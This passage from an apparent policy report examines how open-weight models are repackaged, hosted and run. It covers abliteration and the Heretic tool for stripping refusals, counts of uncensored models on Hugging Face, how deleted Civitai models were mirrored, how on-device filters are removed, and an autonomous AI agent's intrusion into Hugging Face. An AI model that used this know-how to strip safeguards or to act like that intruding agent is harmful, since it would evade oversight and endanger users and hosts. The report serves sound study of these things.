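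A refusal test takes longer. Kaya's jailbreak test used 400 prompts with replies of up to 128 fragments of text, or at most 51,200 fragments for each version of the model. At the speeds that llama.cpp's documentation gives for a typical 8-billion-parameter model, the original would need about half an hour to generate that many, and the 4-bit copy 12 minutes. A person or another model then has to score the replies. A volunteer who publishes a few models a month could do this, but one who converts dozens a day, in several formats each, probably couldn't without help.

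To verify a file, outsiders mainly need better records of how it was made. When Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight compressed files from four repositories, they had to supply missing details about how the quantizer had been compiled and the precision of each part. Seven of the rebuilt files then matched the published ones exactly on ordinary PC processors. Liu and Tsai also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on every system they tested, with almost no loss of quality. That setting isn't llama.cpp's default, and GGUF has no field for recording how the quantizer was built.

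The maintainers of llama.cpp and GGUF could change the default and add the field. Repackagers would then produce checkable files without learning anything new, much as users got safetensors without asking for it. I expect this would achieve more than appealing to individual volunteers.

 

Even then, rebuilding shows only that the repackager converted the original faithfully. It can detect a flaw planted during compression, but not the attack that Egashira and colleagues describe, in which the original is already malicious and the conversion is faithful. It also can't show whether the sample text behind an importance matrix was a sensible choice. Both cases require tests of how the compressed model behaves.

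Hobbyist repackagers would gain little from the extra work, but a hub could reward them by displaying test results next to the download button.

Repackagers can do very little to prevent harm from misuse. Even if every well-known repackager refused to convert models stripped of their safeguards, the people who make those models could convert them in minutes with the same public tools.

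## Observations of hosting hubs and the models they carry

People who strip a model of its safeguards can convert and compress the result themselves, but they still need somewhere to publish it. For text models, that is nearly always Hugging Face. Researchers and reporters have partly documented what Hugging Face deletes and where people go afterwards.

### What a hub can do, and what Hugging Face forbids

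Deletion is the bluntest of a hub's tools. A hub can also:

- gate a model, so that people must accept conditions or ask for access
- label it, for example as "Not-For-All-Audiences"
- rank it lower in search results
- scan uploads and block known files
- suspend the uploader's account
- switch off extras, such as the page where visitors can try a model in their browser

These tools affect different people. A lower search ranking only affects people who don't already know the model's name. A gate deters people who don't want to give an email address. Deletion stops everyone who goes to the model's page, but not people who already have the file.

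Hugging Face tried measures short of removal in June 2022, after Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning YouTuber, uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from the forum 4chan. Three days later the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote in a public comment thread that he disapproved of the experiment. He said the model could stay if Kilcher added more warnings and turned off the browser demo and one-click deployment, which would make it harder for less technical people to use. Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case, so Delangue's conditions in effect served as one.

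Hugging Face's policy now prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. It also bans sexual content involving minors and sexual content "created without explicit consent". Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* presents consent as the idea behind the rules. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must also take steps in advance to reduce the risk that others will use their files to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. A further clause lets the company moderate machine-learning content case by case, even if the content doesn't clearly break a listed rule, but ConductAtlas points out that the clause sets no criteria or procedure.

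Hugging Face can therefore refuse almost anything, but an uploader can't easily predict what it will refuse. Even careful readers disagree about what its policy forbids. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of models made to recreate a real person's likeness, concluded that the policy explicitly prohibits models of identifiable people who haven't consented. Two months later, in July 2025, 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbids models made to recreate a real person's likeness.

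Hubs mostly enforce their rules in response to complaints. Hugging Face lets users flag models, and its moderators review the flagged ones. *Deepfakes on Demand* found almost 200 deepfake models on the hub, built on two popular image generators, and suggested that enforcement was reactive. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* gives a reasonable explanation: models change fast, and the more kinds of content they can produce, the more of it may be harmful. A moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it, but a model file is a long list of numbers, and the same model may write both a villain's dialogue and a real threat.

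The code-hosting company GitHub deals with this by looking at a project's context. GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* lists what its reviewers may consider, including how a project is configured and marketed, what is written in its documentation, and which sites it links to. This is workable, but much of the evidence then comes from the uploader's own words.

### Counting models without safeguards

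The most popular way to remove refusals from a text model is abliteration. It grew out of a 2024 discovery by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a model's activations shift in a particular direction when it refuses a request. Someone who finds that direction can edit the weights, without retraining, so that the activations can no longer shift that way. Heretic, a free tool by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, automates the process. The user types two lines of instructions and may wait only a few minutes, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. In May 2026, NPR reported that Hugging Face had over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

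Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the hub more broadly, using 18 terms such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay". By September 2025 he had found 8,608 repositories of text models from 1,303 accounts. More than half of the repositories contained GGUF files. Together the repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone had 38.4 million at the time, so stripped models are a small part of what people download.

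Sokhansanj ran 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 prompts to check that the modified models behaved as their names suggested. The modified models complied with 80.0 percent of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent. Some prompts were requests for a phishing script or a drug recipe, but others were for things that only Chinese rules forbid, such as a poem praising Tibetan independence. The gap was wider for plainly harmful instructions, where compliance rose from almost zero in the unmodified models to more than 75 percent in the modified ones.

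Five accounts had 60.6 percent of the downloads, and the top 20 had 85.8 percent. (The study's abstract says the top 5 percent of accounts rather than the top five, apparently by mistake.) One repackager, mradermacher, had 21.5 percent. Hugging Face could therefore reach most of the traffic by dealing with 20 uploaders. But several of them convert all kinds of models in bulk, including bartowski, who also uploaded LM Studio Community's compressed Qwen, so suspending them would also remove many ordinary files. The top five lead partly because people trust their conversions, so if they were suspended, others would probably take their place.

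Sokhansanj also reports that compressed models had about a tenth of the downloads, and infers that people mostly want full-precision files they can modify further. This seems inconsistent with his other numbers. He counts 2.76 million downloads for all GGUF files but more than 9.2 million for mradermacher alone, and every mradermacher model he tested was a GGUF file. He took the compression level from labels, which are often missing, so the one-tenth figure is probably unreliable.

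A keyword search misses uncensored models whose makers don't describe them as uncensored. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) also looked for these models by examining what a model is related to. The page for one of their examples, ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, doesn't call the model uncensored, but it lists a training dataset known to contain harmful material.

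They collected 17,104 text models and 1,309 datasets and drew a graph, in which a link means that one item was made from another by fine-tuning, merging, compression or copying. They labelled 2,436 of the models and 171 of the datasets by hand, using the descriptions. Then they trained a neural network to label the rest. The network starts with a list of numbers h for each item, taken mainly from its description, and computes a new list for item v from its neighbours u:

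h′(v) = Σ α(v,u) × W × h(u)

W is a table of weights the network learns, and α(v,u) is the share of attention it gives to each neighbour. A model with a bland description but a toxic dataset and an uncensored parent therefore ends up with numbers that resemble theirs. The method correctly classified 98.9 percent of the hand-labelled models, compared with 74.2 percent for keyword matching. The hand labels were based on what the models' makers had written, so the accuracy figure partly measures agreement with the makers' own descriptions. As a further check, the team ran 84 of the models identified as uncensored, which answered 69 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 23 percent for 22 censored models.

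The result was 11,598 uncensored models, but a hub couldn't use that as a deletion list. It includes models that never had safeguards to remove, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model with 20 million downloads. Compressed copies of other uncensored models make up 8,647 of the total, which leaves about 2,950 distinct ones. The models' advertised purposes also vary, and Lin and colleagues found 3,446 meant for sexual role-play and 413 for offensive cybersecurity.

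| Source | Date of count | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Text models without safeguards, as judged by the graph method | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching any of 18 terms | 8,608 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models only | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | Over 6,500 |

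The later counts use narrower definitions, which is the only reason the totals seem to fall over time. Only NPR's two figures count the same thing at different times, and they show a tenfold rise in roughly two years.

The most useful figure on displacement in Lin and colleagues' study is that a third of their uncensored models (3,826) were also on at least one of five smaller hubs. Those hubs copy models from Hugging Face to build their own collections, so many of these models had a substitute online before anyone had removed anything. The Chinese hub OpenCSG had 2,473 of them and ModelScope had 1,670. Sokhansanj had set ModelScope aside on the grounds that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there. Lin and colleagues told the hubs what they had found, and OpenCSG and another Chinese hub, WiseModel, promised to act on it.

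There is some evidence that criminals use such models, but none on how much crime results. Lin and colleagues found 32 posts about them on three underground forums. In some of the posts, experienced users taught others to build a private substitute for the malicious chatbots sold there. The team also traced 52 commercial websites, most of which offered sexual role-play, to 98 of the models.

### One removal in October 2026

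In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a derivative of GLM-5.3 labelled in its name as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker then found similar models still on the site. The same uploader had a second abliterated GLM-5.3, which people could download after accepting some conditions. In the uploader's own tests, it refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. The same account also offered an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. Someone else had uploaded a GLM-5.3 derivative described as built for offensive cybersecurity, and its makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one such model and left the others.

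The wording of the policy may explain part of this. It forbids models *designed* for attacks, and removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that it was designed for that purpose. A name that mentions offensive use is strong evidence that it was. But uploaders can easily avoid a rule that depends on the name by choosing a more neutral one, and this rule wasn't applied to every model whose name mentioned offensive use.

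Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that hosting such models makes the hub "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but argues that this is different from giving anyone who asks a model with the safeguards already removed.

The size of the gap depends on the model. For small models the gap has nearly closed, because Heretic runs on an ordinary laptop. Stripping a model the size of GLM-5.3 takes far more computing power, but so does running it, so people who can use the stripped copy can probably make it themselves. Woodward's argument would be strongest if commercial services ran stripped models for customers without their own hardware. But in October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted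 models.

Fasano and colleagues found that the unmodified GLM-5.3 has weak safeguards. After they removed the safeguards altogether, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate test, according to Stokel-Walker. If every copy without safeguards disappeared, an attacker could return to the original and rephrase a few requests. This would be inconvenient, perhaps seriously so for an automated attack that makes thousands of requests, but the attacker would hardly lose access.

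Weidmann replies that stripping a model doesn't make it malicious. He told Stokel-Walker that abliteration only "turns a model into an answering machine". NPR's interviewees described some legitimate uses: security researchers study attacks with such models, and police may use them to simulate what a terrorist would plan. NPR also reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. Arditi, whose discovery made abliteration possible, said he felt "a bit torn".

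A hub doesn't have to host every model with its refusals removed on equal terms, although Weidmann is right that removing refusals doesn't reveal what a user intends. The hub could ask security researchers to fill in a form for access, and remove openly advertised ransomware tools. This narrow approach would leave most models on the site. Of the models that Lin and colleagues found, under 4 percent were advertised for offensive cybersecurity. The approach would also do little to stop anyone who knows what to look for. Weidmann is already preparing for some displacement from the hubs by working to keep Heretic available in case they start removing abliterated models.

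### What happened after Civitai's bans

Image models provide the best evidence about large removals, because one hub, Civitai, carried out a very large one. Civitai specialises in image generators and adapters, which are small add-ons that teach a generator a new style or face. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected the records of everything on the site in January 2025. About 15 percent of the roughly 221,000 adapters were made to generate images of a particular person. By then, 80 percent of the images that users posted each month were rated above "safe for all ages", up from 41 percent two years earlier.

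Civitai did little enforcement until objections from the companies that process its card payments put its income at stake, although it had always been able to do more. *Deepfakes on Demand* reports that, before then, Civitai had blocked 400 attempts to upload models made for generating child sexual abuse material and was removing perhaps 5 to 10 models a month. After the objections, Civitai tightened its content rules on April 23, 2025, and in May it banned all models of real people. It deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to 404 Media, which relied on Wagner and Cetinic's data.

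Users began copying the models before the deletions started. They organised on the chat service Discord and shared a program that moves files from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. They gave the copies names like "Test model" so that neither moderators nor casual visitors could tell what they were. To find a copy, a user enters the model's old name, old address or file fingerprint on a separate website, which provides a description, sample pictures and a link to the copy on Hugging Face.

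404 Media used this website to trace the roughly 5,000 copies it reported in July 2025, about one in ten of the deleted models. Displacement could have been higher or lower than 10 percent. The archivists probably saved the popular models first, and if a tenth of the models had nine-tenths of the users, most users could still get what they wanted. But those users had to learn that the website existed, and nobody knows how many did.

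Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) followed the ecosystem for another year in *Monet*. They searched eight hubs for image models that advertise something at least one hub's policy prohibits or restricts, and had found 23,947 by May 2026. This broad definition includes copyrighted cartoon characters and suggestive poses, and only 935 of the models reproduce real people. The total counts different versions of a model, and copies on different hubs, separately.

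More of the models in Wang and colleagues' collection date from April 2025 than from any other month. CivArchive, a site that lists models from other hubs and publishes no content policy, carried 62 percent of that month's models. Most of those had arrived from Civitai on April 24, the day after the new rules. The researchers call this a migration and suggest that the policy influenced developers' choice of platform. A bulk copy seems more likely, because every model they found on CivArchive was a mirror of one hosted elsewhere, and thousands of separate developers are unlikely to have moved on the same day.

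They also report that the new rules barely affected uploads to Civitai, with 451 new harmful models there in April and 446 in May. But these counts leave out models that Civitai had deleted before the search. If Civitai had deleted a larger share of the older models, the April figure is too low and the comparison could hide a real drop.

The firmest result is that 997 of the models on CivArchive were no longer on Civitai but were still available. CivArchive hosts few files itself, and its links led to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, in 942 repositories belonging to just 424 accounts. Four-fifths of those repositories had no description or an empty one, so moderation that relies on user reports is very unlikely to find them.

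Much of what escaped Civitai's ban went to Hugging Face, a larger hub whose own policy arguably forbade it. In July 2025, Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of a number of models made to generate sexual images of celebrities, for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The company removed some of the models but left others up, and it didn't ban the few users who had uploaded most of the archive. It said its team was always working to identify such content and invited people to report it.

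Displacement from one hub thus depends on how the next hub behaves. Suppose that 60 percent of the people whom Civitai turns away look for the same model on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face does nothing, S = 0.6. If it catches half of them,

S = 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3

and Civitai's ban prevents 70 percent of the use that it interrupts instead of 40 percent, without Civitai having done anything more. (The numbers are invented.)

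Hugging Face could catch many of these files with little effort. Civitai records a fingerprint for every model, and the archive's search page uses the same fingerprints to lead people to the copies. A shared list of fingerprints would let Hugging Face recognise an exact copy at upload, whatever its name. Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs exchange such lists. Uploaders could evade a list by changing a single byte of a file, but the archive's fingerprint search would then miss that file unless the archivists kept a second index. The method would catch fewer copies of large text models, because people requantize them so often, which changes the fingerprint.

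Wang and colleagues found another way around a ban. Runware, which runs image models for paying customers, offered 3,928 of the models in the researchers' collection, so customers can use those models without downloading them. Like Civitai, such a company needs to take payments, so card processors have leverage over it that they lack over a volunteer archive.

### When the hub itself is attacked

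High coverage makes a hub useful for safety measures but also a good target. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华, 2026) reports that the agent got in through the software that processes uploaded datasets. A loader ran code supplied with a dataset, and a template in a dataset's configuration let the attacker insert commands. Both weaknesses let data carry instructions, as pickle files do.

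From there the agent collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud systems and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached a small number of internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that it had altered any public model, and checked that its own published software was clean. Hugging Face can protect millions of users because they all get models from it, but for the same reason, if the attacker had replaced the files of a few popular models, the altered files would have reached those users.

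Hugging Face's team had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and wanted an AI model to reconstruct what had happened. It first tried leading commercial models, but the analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours a job that usually takes days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported the refusal. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) attributed the intrusion to closed models from OpenAI.

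Boudier (2026) concludes in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a post on Hugging Face's site, that security teams should have an open model installed and ready before they need it. Hugging Face gains when companies use open models, but the example is still a good one. It shows a concrete drawback of safeguards based only on a request's content, and it gives hubs a reason to keep capable general models available. It is weaker support for Weidmann's case, because the investigators used the standard GLM-5.2, with whatever refusals Z.ai had given it, and didn't need one with its refusals removed.

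### What a sound test of displacement would measure

All the evidence on re-uploading concerns files, not displacement, which is the movement of users to other sites. A model that reappears on another site matters only if the people who wanted it find it there, and no published study has yet followed those people.

Hugging Face could run a randomised trial by picking a few hundred comparable models, applying a measure to a random half and leaving the rest unchanged for a couple of months. It would have to exclude clearly illegal material, which must be removed at once. But it could test milder measures for which it has no settled practice, such as gating abliterated models or ranking them lower in search. The unchanged half would show what would have happened without the measure, which matters because interest in any model fades after a few weeks.

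The calculation is then simple. Suppose the gated models fall from 1,000 downloaders a week to 200 while the others hold steady, so the gate stops 800 people. If 320 of them download a close substitute from Hugging Face instead,

S = 320 ÷ 800 = 0.4

If another 160 get a copy from ModelScope or OpenCSG, S rises to 0.6. A hub using only its own logs would therefore understate displacement, so the other hubs would have to share their figures. The count should also include services that run models for customers.

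The researchers would need to count people rather than raw downloads. They should measure at least twice, perhaps after a week and after three months, since a copy may take time to appear. Asking about intended use on the access form would give a rough idea of how many legitimate users give up. People with bad intentions would lie, but legitimate users who abandon the form have no reason to.

Linking downloads to harm is harder still. For sexual images of real people, a study could track victims' reports, or the number of new images on the sites that collect them, before and after a ban. Hacking has no obvious equivalent, because investigators seldom learn which model an attacker used.

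Hugging Face could run a smaller test without setting up an experiment, because it presumably still has the access logs for the GLM-5.3 derivative that it deleted in October. It could count the visitors who have since followed a link to the missing page, and how many of them downloaded the same uploader's gated version within a month.

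## Observations of the programs that run models

An inference runtime has to load the model, whichever hub it comes from. The runtime's maintainers choose default settings that many people probably never change, though anyone who wants to bypass them usually can.

| What the maintainers set | Effect on someone who keeps the setting | How someone else gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| The hub that the program downloads from | Finds only what that hub carries | Downloads the file elsewhere and opens it from disk |
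| Accepted file formats | Can't open formats that may run hidden code | Converts the file |
| Default system prompt | Gets whatever instructions the maintainers wrote | Writes a different prompt |
| Which computers can connect | Strangers can't use the model | Changes one setting |
| Warnings | Learns that a file may be unsafe | Clicks past them |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Gets fewer harmful answers | Deletes the filter or uses another program |

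A runtime should therefore be a good place to protect careless users but a poor place to stop determined ones. The evidence mostly supports this, except that careless users are hard to reach once they have installed the program.

### Who writes llama.cpp

Ollama and LM Studio both depend on llama.cpp, so its maintainers influence the users of those programs as well as its own. Lee and colleagues collected the 7,681 pull requests (proposed code changes) that the maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. They grouped the changes by the files affected and the contributors by signs such as email domain and stated employer. They also read company announcements, blogs and project discussions to find out why firms took part.

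In the first few quarters, individuals without company backing wrote about 65 percent of the accepted changes. By 2026 their share had fallen to about 30 percent, because company employees and the project's core team were writing more. Chipmakers have a motive to contribute, since a chip that runs local models well is easier to sell. Nvidia's engineers now write about half the changes to llama.cpp's support for Vulkan, a standard meant to work on any maker's graphics chips. Some of that work relies on features only Nvidia hardware has.

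Model developers contributed far less. Lee and colleagues looked at 69 model families with at least five accepted changes each. The median developer had contributed nothing to the code that runs its own models, and all the developers together had written 6.7 percent of the changes. Only seven companies had contributed, and Alibaba and Meta, whose models lead the download counts, were not among them. If Alibaba wanted a safety check to run alongside Qwen on home computers, it would have to start contributing or rely on other people to write it. Lee and colleagues propose requiring developers of larger open models to supply tested code for running them, which would also give developers more control over how their templates and default prompts work in practice.

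The core team of llama.cpp moved to Hugging Face in February 2026, partly because its company, ggml.ai, had no lasting way to fund maintenance. Georgi Gerganov, who started llama.cpp, had founded the company in 2023 to support the project, and two investors paid for the early work. The code kept its open-source licence after the move. Hugging Face's staff had already added the script that converts the hub's files to GGUF and the option to download a model straight from the hub.

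Lee and colleagues describe Hugging Face as approaching an "obligatory passage point", the sociologist Michel Callon's term for a place that everyone must go through to get what they want. This could help safety measures, because one company could both attach a warning to a model on the hub and have llama.cpp display it. But "obligatory" is too strong for now, because llama.cpp opens files from any source, Ollama runs its own registry, and anyone may copy the code. Hugging Face controls the easiest route, so it can influence most users but can't stop someone who is prepared to take another.

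Hugging Face's position also depends on the trust of rival chipmakers. Lee and colleagues argue that these companies share its platform because none of them controls it. They cite a report that Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia to avoid having one dominant investor. Hugging Face has since agreed to sell itself to Nvidia, which gives AMD and Intel a reason to support an alternative.

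Counts of code changes don't measure how much power anyone has, because a corrected spelling mistake counts as much as a new default hub. They also leave out how many people use a feature and who wins when contributors disagree. The falling share of changes made by individuals doesn't necessarily mean that fewer individuals take part. If individuals made 65 of 100 changes in one quarter and 65 of 217 in a later one, their share would fall from 65 to 30 percent without anyone leaving. Lee and colleagues couldn't identify an employer for the people behind 30.2 percent of the model-related changes, and some of those people may work for developers that appear to contribute nothing.

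### Could the maintainers refuse to run a model?

llama.cpp can't run a model with a new internal design until someone writes code for it. By March 2026 it supported 104 model families. If the maintainers refused to add the next one, home users would have to wait for someone else to do the work.

The wait might be short, because the median model family has needed only five accepted changes. The maintainers also couldn't use this power against models whose safeguards have been removed. An abliterated Qwen has the same design as the original and differs only in some parameter values, so any program that runs the original will also run the abliterated version.

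### Filters in open programs

The best-known filter in an open program came with Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Its safety checker was a separate model that turned each finished picture into a list of numbers, compared that list with stored lists representing sexual concepts, and blacked out the picture if any match was too close. The checker ran on the user's computer as the last step of an ordinary script. In Hugging Face's image-generation library, a user could turn it off by setting one option to "None", and hobbyists' programs often left it out.

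The checker was still useful to companies that didn't want to show customers unexpected nudity, but people who wanted sexual images could remove it with less effort than it took to write a good prompt.

llama.cpp's maintainers could try to make a filter harder to remove by spreading it through the program. The code changes quickly, at an average of about seven accepted changes a day, so anyone maintaining a separate version would have to keep up. However, removing a filter is usually a small edit that a script can repeat for each new release. Users could also just keep the last version without the filter, which would go on running every model it already supported.

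*Beyond Training* rates 20 ways of controlling models while they run, and finds that commercial providers already operate the underlying technology for 15 of them. But it finds that these 15 are ready to use only when whoever runs the model cooperates. On a home computer, the person running the model is also the person the controls are meant to restrict.

### Phones and operating systems

A filter is harder to remove when one company controls the model, the program and the device. Apple, Google and Microsoft each provide a small language model with their operating systems, and apps use it through the company's software.

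Apple screens all input to its model, including the app's instructions, and all output, according to Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025). Developers must also agree to "maintain reasonable guardrails" of their own, according to the contract wording reproduced in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*. Apple can suspend or end a person's access for breaking its rules, under its usage terms.

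On Android, a system service called AICore runs the model, keeps it up to date and applies safety filters, according to Google's *Gemini Nano*. Android Authority reports that at least one feature built on AICore doesn't work on phones with an unlocked bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. People unlock it to install a modified system, which might let them tamper with the filters if the feature still worked.

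By default, Microsoft filters prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in Phi Silica, a model included in Windows. App developers can adjust the sensitivity, but answers in the most severe category stay blocked. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Phi Silica*, an app also needs a "package identity", by which Windows recognises it, before it can use the model. Microsoft's *Phi Silica transparency note* says the filters "mitigate but do not eliminate" the risk that someone will use prompts to make the model misbehave.

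These companies can also change a model on devices that people already own, which no developer of an open-weight model can do. A mistake by one company can therefore suddenly break other developers' apps. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a thread on Apple's forum, a developer reports that requests which had worked for weeks began to fail around the release of iOS 26.5, even with a more permissive setting. Another, in *Foundation Models*, found that the new model in a test version of iOS 27 refused a health app's prompts containing words such as "progesterone" and "glucose", although Apple's filter had let them through. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a developer complains that the filter rejected any news article about someone dying. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often the filters make mistakes.

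These measures probably prevent little serious misuse. In 2025 Apple's model had only about 3 billion parameters, and Apple advised developers against using it to write code. Someone planning a cyberattack would choose a better model, and could often run it on the same device. Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) advertises support for open-source models, and a related Apple presentation tells developers they can use one by supplying its ID. Google keeps Gemini Nano off some modified phones, but it also publishes the open-weight Gemma models, which people can run in llama.cpp without Google's filters. Apple could go further on the iPhone, where it decides which apps its store carries, but Windows PCs and Macs will run programs from almost anywhere.

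The companies have also given up most of their ability to notice misuse in order to protect privacy. Microsoft receives no prompts or answers from Phi Silica, and Google's AICore keeps no record of prompts or answers after processing them. A filter on the device can block a request, but the company won't know if the same person tries 200 variations of it.

### What a safe default achieves

Of the default settings in programs that run models, network access has the best data. When installed directly, Ollama by default accepts connections only from the same computer. The standard command for running it through Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs, opens it to other computers. Online tutorials also tell people to change the setting so they can reach their model from elsewhere. Ollama has no built-in password protection, so a stranger who finds an open server can use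 its models, delete them or install new ones.

For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned the public internet for Ollama servers every day for a year, except for three days when collection failed. On an average day, 13,254 addresses responded. The number rose from 10,473 in February 2025 to 16,059 a year later. The scan missed servers on IPv6 addresses and those whose owners had moved Ollama to a different port.

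Other counts are higher. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) reports 32,723 reachable Ollama servers on July 4, 2026, and 1,221 running llama.cpp. Press reports have used an estimate of 300,000. Part of the difference may come from adding up all the addresses seen over a period. Xu and colleagues found 152,137 different addresses over the year, more than 11 times their daily average, and saw about a quarter of those on only one day.

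None of these studies shows how many servers the safe default keeps closed, because scans can't find private installations. Scans also don't reveal what share of the open servers came from the Docker command. Ollama could find out by changing that command to allow only local connections too. About 775 new addresses appeared each day in Xu and colleagues' data. If the Docker command is a major cause of open servers, that number should fall within weeks of the change.

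Either way, the servers' owners would be the main beneficiaries. Closing the servers would also take free computing power away from strangers who want to write spam. It would not affect someone who misuses a model on their own computer, since they have no reason to let other people connect.

### How quickly people install fixes

Defaults affect new installations. To protect existing ones, the maintainers need people to update, and on exposed servers almost nobody does.

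Xu and colleagues studied five security flaws that Ollama had fixed. For each flaw, they listed the addresses running a version from before the fix and checked them again at the end of the year. Between 0.43 and 2.90 percent had upgraded, depending on the flaw, and 30 to 65 percent had disappeared. These ranges imply that, for any of the flaws, at most about 8 percent of the remaining addresses had upgraded.

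One of the flaws could expose users' access tokens. The share of servers running a version from before its fix fell from 55 to 24 percent in seven months. Most of that drop came from old servers disappearing and new ones starting out with a recent version, rather than from owners installing the fix.

The true upgrade rate is probably somewhat higher than Xu and colleagues' figures, because a computer that changed its address during the year counts as having disappeared even if its owner had upgraded. Decoys may also distort the results. The most common version over the whole year was 0.1.33, from 2024, the last release before Ollama fixed a notorious flaw that let attackers run code on a server. A security firm trying to attract attackers might well choose that version. Xu and colleagues don't list decoys among their study's limitations, although Censys had suspected that about half the servers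 in its own scan were decoys.

On February 25, 2026, Ollama released a fix for a bug that let a stranger read a server's memory, including passwords for other services and other people's conversations. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the security firm Cyera publicised the bug, under the name Bleeding Llama, on May 5. Server owners therefore had almost ten weeks to install the new version before attackers could read about the flaw. At the rates Xu and colleagues measured, few existing owners would have done so.

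The bug was in the part of Ollama that loads GGUF files (The Hacker News, *Ollama Vulnerability*, 2026). Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a similar bug by feeding altered GGUF files to a model loader more than 12 million times over 24 hours, but it never crashed. They did find a different flaw in llama.cpp that lets one user of a shared server open another's saved conversation. This worked in all 200 attempts. The intruder needs a valid login, so adding a password to the server wouldn't have fixed the flaw.

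Automatic updates would help people who never think about these issues, but an updater can have flaws too. In May 2026, NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn off Ollama's updater because it had security flaws that Ollama had not yet fixed.

Slow updating would also blunt a llama.cpp update that blocked a dangerous model's file, since many existing users might not install it for years.

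## What package registries learned from removing software

The owners of exposed Ollama servers hardly ever install updates, but people who build software with package managers often install them too soon. Their machines fetch the newest version of a package every time they install it, usually with nobody watching, so a bad release can reach tens of thousands of computers in an hour or two.

PyPI, the main registry for Python software, distributes runtimes such as vLLM, and npm distributes JavaScript programs such as the coding assistant Pi. Both registries have spent years removing malware and publish better figures about it than any model hub does. GitHub set a second precedent when it removed programs that people wanted to keep, and the outcome was very different.

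### How malware gets into a registry

Anyone can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and whoever uses it runs the publisher's code. Attackers can exploit this by choosing a name that people will mistake for that of a popular package. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) describes a PyPI package called "jeIlyfish", with a capital I in place of the first L, that stole programmers' login keys. A single batch of look-alikes may reach few people. An attacker who uploaded 40 of them to npm in 2017 reached an estimated 50 users in 12 days. But look-alikes are easy to produce in bulk, and in March 2024 so many were uploaded to PyPI that it temporarily suspended new uploads, according to *CHASE* (2026).

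A poisoned update can reach far more people. The attacker takes over a popular package and publishes a new version containing malware, and everyone who asks for the newest version gets it. Some attackers get in with a maintainer's password, which may have been easy to guess or leaked from another site (PyPI, 2023). Others steal a token, a long string that lets a program upload releases without anyone logging in. In *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, Larson (2026) described attacks on PyPI as shifting from look-alike packages to widely installed ones. Larson lists Xinference, a program for running models, among the recent targets.

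### Compulsory two-factor login

Two-factor login makes a stolen password less useful by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone or a hardware key. GitHub, which owns npm, began requiring it for code contributors in March 2023. According to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024), nearly 95 percent of the contributors who received the requirement that year complied, and support requests about two-factor login fell by a third. npm had extended a similar rule to the maintainers of its top 500 packages in 2022, Dark Reading reported. PyPI offered 4,000 free hardware keys to maintainers of its most-downloaded packages in July 2022 and required two-factor login for everyone from January 1, 2024, according to PyPI (2024).

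So within a year or two, a registry can change how nearly all its publishers log in. The number of attacks this prevented is less clear, because GitHub's report covers uptake and support requests but not stolen accounts.

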